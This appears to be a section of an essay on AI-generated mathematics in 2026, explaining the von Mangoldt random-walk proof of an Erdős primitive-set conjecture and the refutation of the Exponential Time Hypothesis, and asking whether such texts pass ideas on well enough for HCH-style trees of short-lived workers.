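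## Have AI systems produced new ideas that others could use from the page?

New mathematics also makes it harder for a model to rely on memory, since its training can't have included a proof that nobody had found. In 2026 AI systems solved many well-known open problems. Mathematicians then tried to use the texts these systems produced, sometimes with the help of other models, and their attempts provide some evidence about whether the texts could pass on the ideas in them.

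### A random walk through the divisors

One of the clearest cases concerns primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive and {4, 6, 12} is not. Mathematicians measure the size of such a set by adding up 1/(n log n) for every n in it. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers are large, this total can't be much more than 1. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

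In April 2026 a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the method and develop it further in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The group includes Jared Lichtman, who had proved the earlier bound, and Terence Tao.

The method starts at some number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen divisor until it reaches 1. Every number on this walk divides the ones before it, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. For example, a walk from 12 can go to 4 or 6 but can't visit both, because neither divides the other. The chances of visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If each n has a chance of at least about 1/(n log n), the conjecture follows.

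The problem is then to find a walk that visits numbers this often. The table compares two.

| | Always divide by the largest prime factor | Divide by a random prime or prime power |
|---|---|---|
| First step from 12 | 4 | 4 (44%), 6 (28%) or 3 (28%) |
| Bound for sets of large numbers | about 1.78 | about 1 |

Erdős's original 1935 argument effectively uses the walk on the left, though he didn't describe it that way, and much of the later work also relied on it. That walk drifts towards numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and correcting for this makes the bound worse.

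The walk on the right divides n by its divisor q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where the von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. For n = 12, the possible values of q are 2, 4 and 3. Their Λ values are log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12, so the probabilities add up to 1. The same is true for every n, because its prime factors, counted with repetition, multiply to n.

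The rest of the proof assigns weights to the walks. For every n from x up to some very large limit, we want the walks passing through n to have a total weight of 1/(n log n). Walks that begin at multiples of n contribute some of this weight. Alexeev and colleagues prove that these walks never contribute too much, so we can make up any shortfall by starting extra walks at n itself. They call a weight with this property "sub-invariant". Since each walk visits at most one member of a primitive set, the set's total can't exceed the combined weight of all the starting points, which is 1 plus an error that shrinks as x grows.

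### What the run wrote and what people added

The model took about 80 minutes to find its proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Number theorists often use the von Mangoldt function, and mathematicians had already used random chains to study similar sets, but nobody seems to have used this walk for primitive sets before.

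The walk therefore has a good claim to be a new concept by the standard used for a tree. Nobody gave it to the model, and its definition splits up a problem that experts had been stuck on. As with the domino colouring, nobody could have asked for the key lemma, that 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant, until somebody had thought of the walk.

The people then put the idea into a more useful form. In a 2026 post with the paper's title on his blog, What's new, Tao credited the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to the new walk, "though not quite in the notation and framework" that the paper uses. The paper defines such walks in general, includes the older arguments as another example, and identifies sub-invariance as the property to check.

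The researchers also had to modify the walk for other problems, because it can jump over a primitive set. From 12, for example, it can go straight to 3 and miss both 4 and 6. One older theorem states that no primitive set of numbers greater than 1 has a larger total than the primes, whose total is about 1.637. For a short proof of this, the researchers needed a walk that always stops at a prime. From 8, the original walk goes to 4, 2 or 1 with equal probability, while the modified walk goes to 4 a third of the time and to 2 otherwise. The paper credits people with the walk for this theorem and with suggesting the estimates it needed, while GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the initial proof.

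Another autonomous run proved a second conjecture from 1966. It states roughly that a sufficiently dense set contains an infinite sequence, about as dense as the set allows, in which each number divides the next. The paper's proof runs the walk in reverse, from 1 upwards. The researchers also used versions of the walk to settle two more open questions about primitive sets, with varying amounts of AI help.

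People outside the group could use the idea too. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found versions for polynomials and for permutations, and Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer a separate Erdős question. A comment on the web page for that question, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, describes a "messy" exchange with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro after a single prompt was not enough.

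This is encouraging for the part of HCH that passes concepts on. The definition of the walk fits in a line. It also needs a rule of use (1/(n log n) is sub-invariant) and a cue for when to try it (on sets where no member divides another), but all three fit in a short paragraph. However, a reader would need to know some number theory. Chojecki could also decide what to carry from one instance to the next, while in a tree another short-lived worker would have to do that.

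### Was the run lucky?

Since the walk came from a single long run, it supports leaving the conceptual step to one powerful node. Knowing how the model arrived at it would tell us more about trees, but OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Mathematicians discussed this summary on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the page for the conjecture about large numbers. The model tried random chains early in the run, dropped them about halfway through, and at one point began to look for counterexamples. It then returned to random chains, with weights similar to those in the older work. The published summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function. A user later asked the model to audit its reasoning, and its answer suggested that it had kept this approach because the "defects were more repairable". But the model couldn't identify where the function had come from, and a model's account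 of its earlier reasoning may not be accurate.

One commenter thought the run had been lucky, because a natural variant that removes a single prime at each step seemed to give the wrong weights. Another replied that the original walk works because the weight arriving at n depends on the size of n and not on its prime factors, so a simple formula like 1/(n log n) can be nearly consistent with itself.

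Arb Research, a consulting firm, then provided ten more runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problem, having asked the model not to search the internet. Eight runs ended with a claimed proof, after 38 to 67 minutes. Almost all the runs tried to construct a random chain with a good chance of visiting each number, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt walk. Two runs used independent random clocks attached to the primes, and mathematicians on the page developed this idea into a process that produces the von Mangoldt walk.

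So this model often found a good approach to this problem. If eight runs in ten can find one, a tree needs only a few suggestions and can spend most of its effort on checking them. One commenter pointed out that people were running models thousands of times on Erdős's problems and mostly reporting the successes. Arb avoided part of this bias by including failures, but it chose a problem that the model had already solved. The success rate could be far lower on a problem chosen before anyone knew whether the model could solve it.

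The original run also shows what might go wrong if we split the work among shorter-lived workers. Halfway through, it had abandoned the approach that eventually worked. If it had ended there and left a note for a successor, the note might have recommended searching for counterexamples instead. A fair test for HCH would give the problem to copies of the same model with a much lower limit on their reasoning, let them pass on only short notes, and measure how often they recover the idea.

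### Using the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given n switches and a list of rules, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each rule names positions for three switches and requires at least one of those switches to be in its named position. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

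In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)), where c is a constant, ignoring less important factors. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

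The first version of OpenAI's proof apparently conveyed its ideas poorly. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, found it completely unreadable, according to Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams worked on the result before its release, and the team produced a clearer version. The team also plans to write a proof that people can read in full.

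OpenAI announced the result on October 26. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity and gave up some of the speed. Simplifying a proof is hard without understanding how it works, so they had probably learned the method as well as the conclusion. Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's proof.

#### Using only the result

Researchers could also use the refutation without studying its method. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) examines which other problems the new algorithms might speed up. Some of these problems involve finding a set of points in a network that are connected to one another, directly or through other points in the set. The natural way to write this as a 3-SAT problem uses roughly n log n switches for a network of n points. Putting that number into the formula gives a running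 time worse than 2^n, so the translation doesn't help.

Many papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to get somewhat weaker results by assuming an older hypothesis, from 1990, that the new algorithms don't contradict.

An HCH tree with bounded messages should be able to share results this way, since the statement fits in a line and can come with a pointer to a computer-checked proof.

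#### Using the method

Other readers drew conclusions from the text that it hadn't stated. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes a construction with several levels, each of which squares the number of nodes and reduces the relevant exponent by a constant factor. Four levels turn two nodes into 65,536, so every further improvement needs a vastly larger problem. The paper estimates that no algorithm of this type would help with general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

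*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates a similar limit from the parameters in OpenAI's paper. The algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points* also uses Anthropic's construction in a new way, to count how many settings satisfy exactly j of the rules, for every j. This refutes another published hypothesis, a consequence that neither company's paper mentioned.

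Here readers found a new use without any cue, but they had the full text and years of training in the subject. A worker with 15 minutes and a one-line summary would have been much less likely to notice that the same construction could count settings.

### New theory or known tools?

Many mathematicians think AI systems have mostly been combining known methods. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports on a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample applied existing tools to this problem for the first time. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically, because such proofs usually require new insights that help with other problems.

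The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave another explanation for why known tools can achieve so much. He said that AI systems can try all the known methods and can continue for longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. This persistence is an argument for long lifetimes, because a worker who has to stop after a few pages may never reach the point where an unpromising method begins to work.

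In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that a certain probability decreases at a polynomial rate, but he left open whether it decreases exponentially. An OpenAI model later proved that it does, as Yuen describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He says the model's proof begins where his paper stopped and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his strategy. His written proof therefore seems to have given the model a good place to start, though he expected to need some time to digest the model's result.

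Tao was more enthusiastic about the walk on divisors. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, he said the link it revealed between random processes and the structure of whole numbers would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the original problem. Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, made fun of comparing AI with mathematicians in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He wrote that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well, then said he was kidding.

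For an HCH tree, being built from known parts counts little against a concept. Colouring the squares of a grid, for example, combines a chessboard with counting. Having a short definition that helps with other problems matters more, and the walk on divisors easily qualifies.

It is harder to say that the model built a theory. In What's new, Tao described an emerging "developmental anatomy of integers", which treats a number as something that gains or loses prime factors over time. This idea came from comparing several AI-generated proofs with earlier research, and mathematicians did much of the comparing. One commenter on Bloom's page suspected that models at the time were still weak at developing a strategy and constructing a new, coherent account of a subject. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, so that judgement may be out of date.

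The same commenter noticed that AI-generated proofs often cover routine steps at length and don't emphasize the most original ones. This would be a serious fault in a bounded message. Other workers can usually fill in the routine steps, so a sender with little space should describe the new idea and omit most of the rest.

### Correct papers that are hard to understand

Readers often complained about the writing. Gasarch wrote that most, and perhaps all, of the AI-generated papers released in October were hard to read even for experts. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher says that an AI-generated solution to a problem he had posed was superficially well written but introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. He suspects that most human mathematicians would at some point have found the argument too complicated and looked for a simpler one.

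Extra notation would be a particular problem for workers with short lifetimes, who could spend all their time learning it even if every step of the proof is easy.

Models may be able to make some proofs clearer themselves. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and according to Gasarch, he got one. A tree could likewise assign workers to rewrite what others had found. Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means placing it in the context of past work and future directions. For the conjecture about primitive sets, AI tools made generating and verifying the proof very fast, but he found that digesting it still took more time and expert human attention. Aaronson (2026) wrote that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis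 arrived while researchers were still struggling to digest earlier results.

Experts also accept results before studying the proofs. Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, though he had not verified the refutation himself. Yuen presumed the proof about his own problem was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean version.

A worker in a tree could likewise pass on a definition and a checked proof without understanding either. If the next worker has to adapt the method, the tree should first test whether anyone understands it. For example, it could give a fresh worker the definition of the walk on divisors and ask her to change it so that it never jumps over a prime. Someone who had only memorised the proof would have little idea how to handle the number 8.
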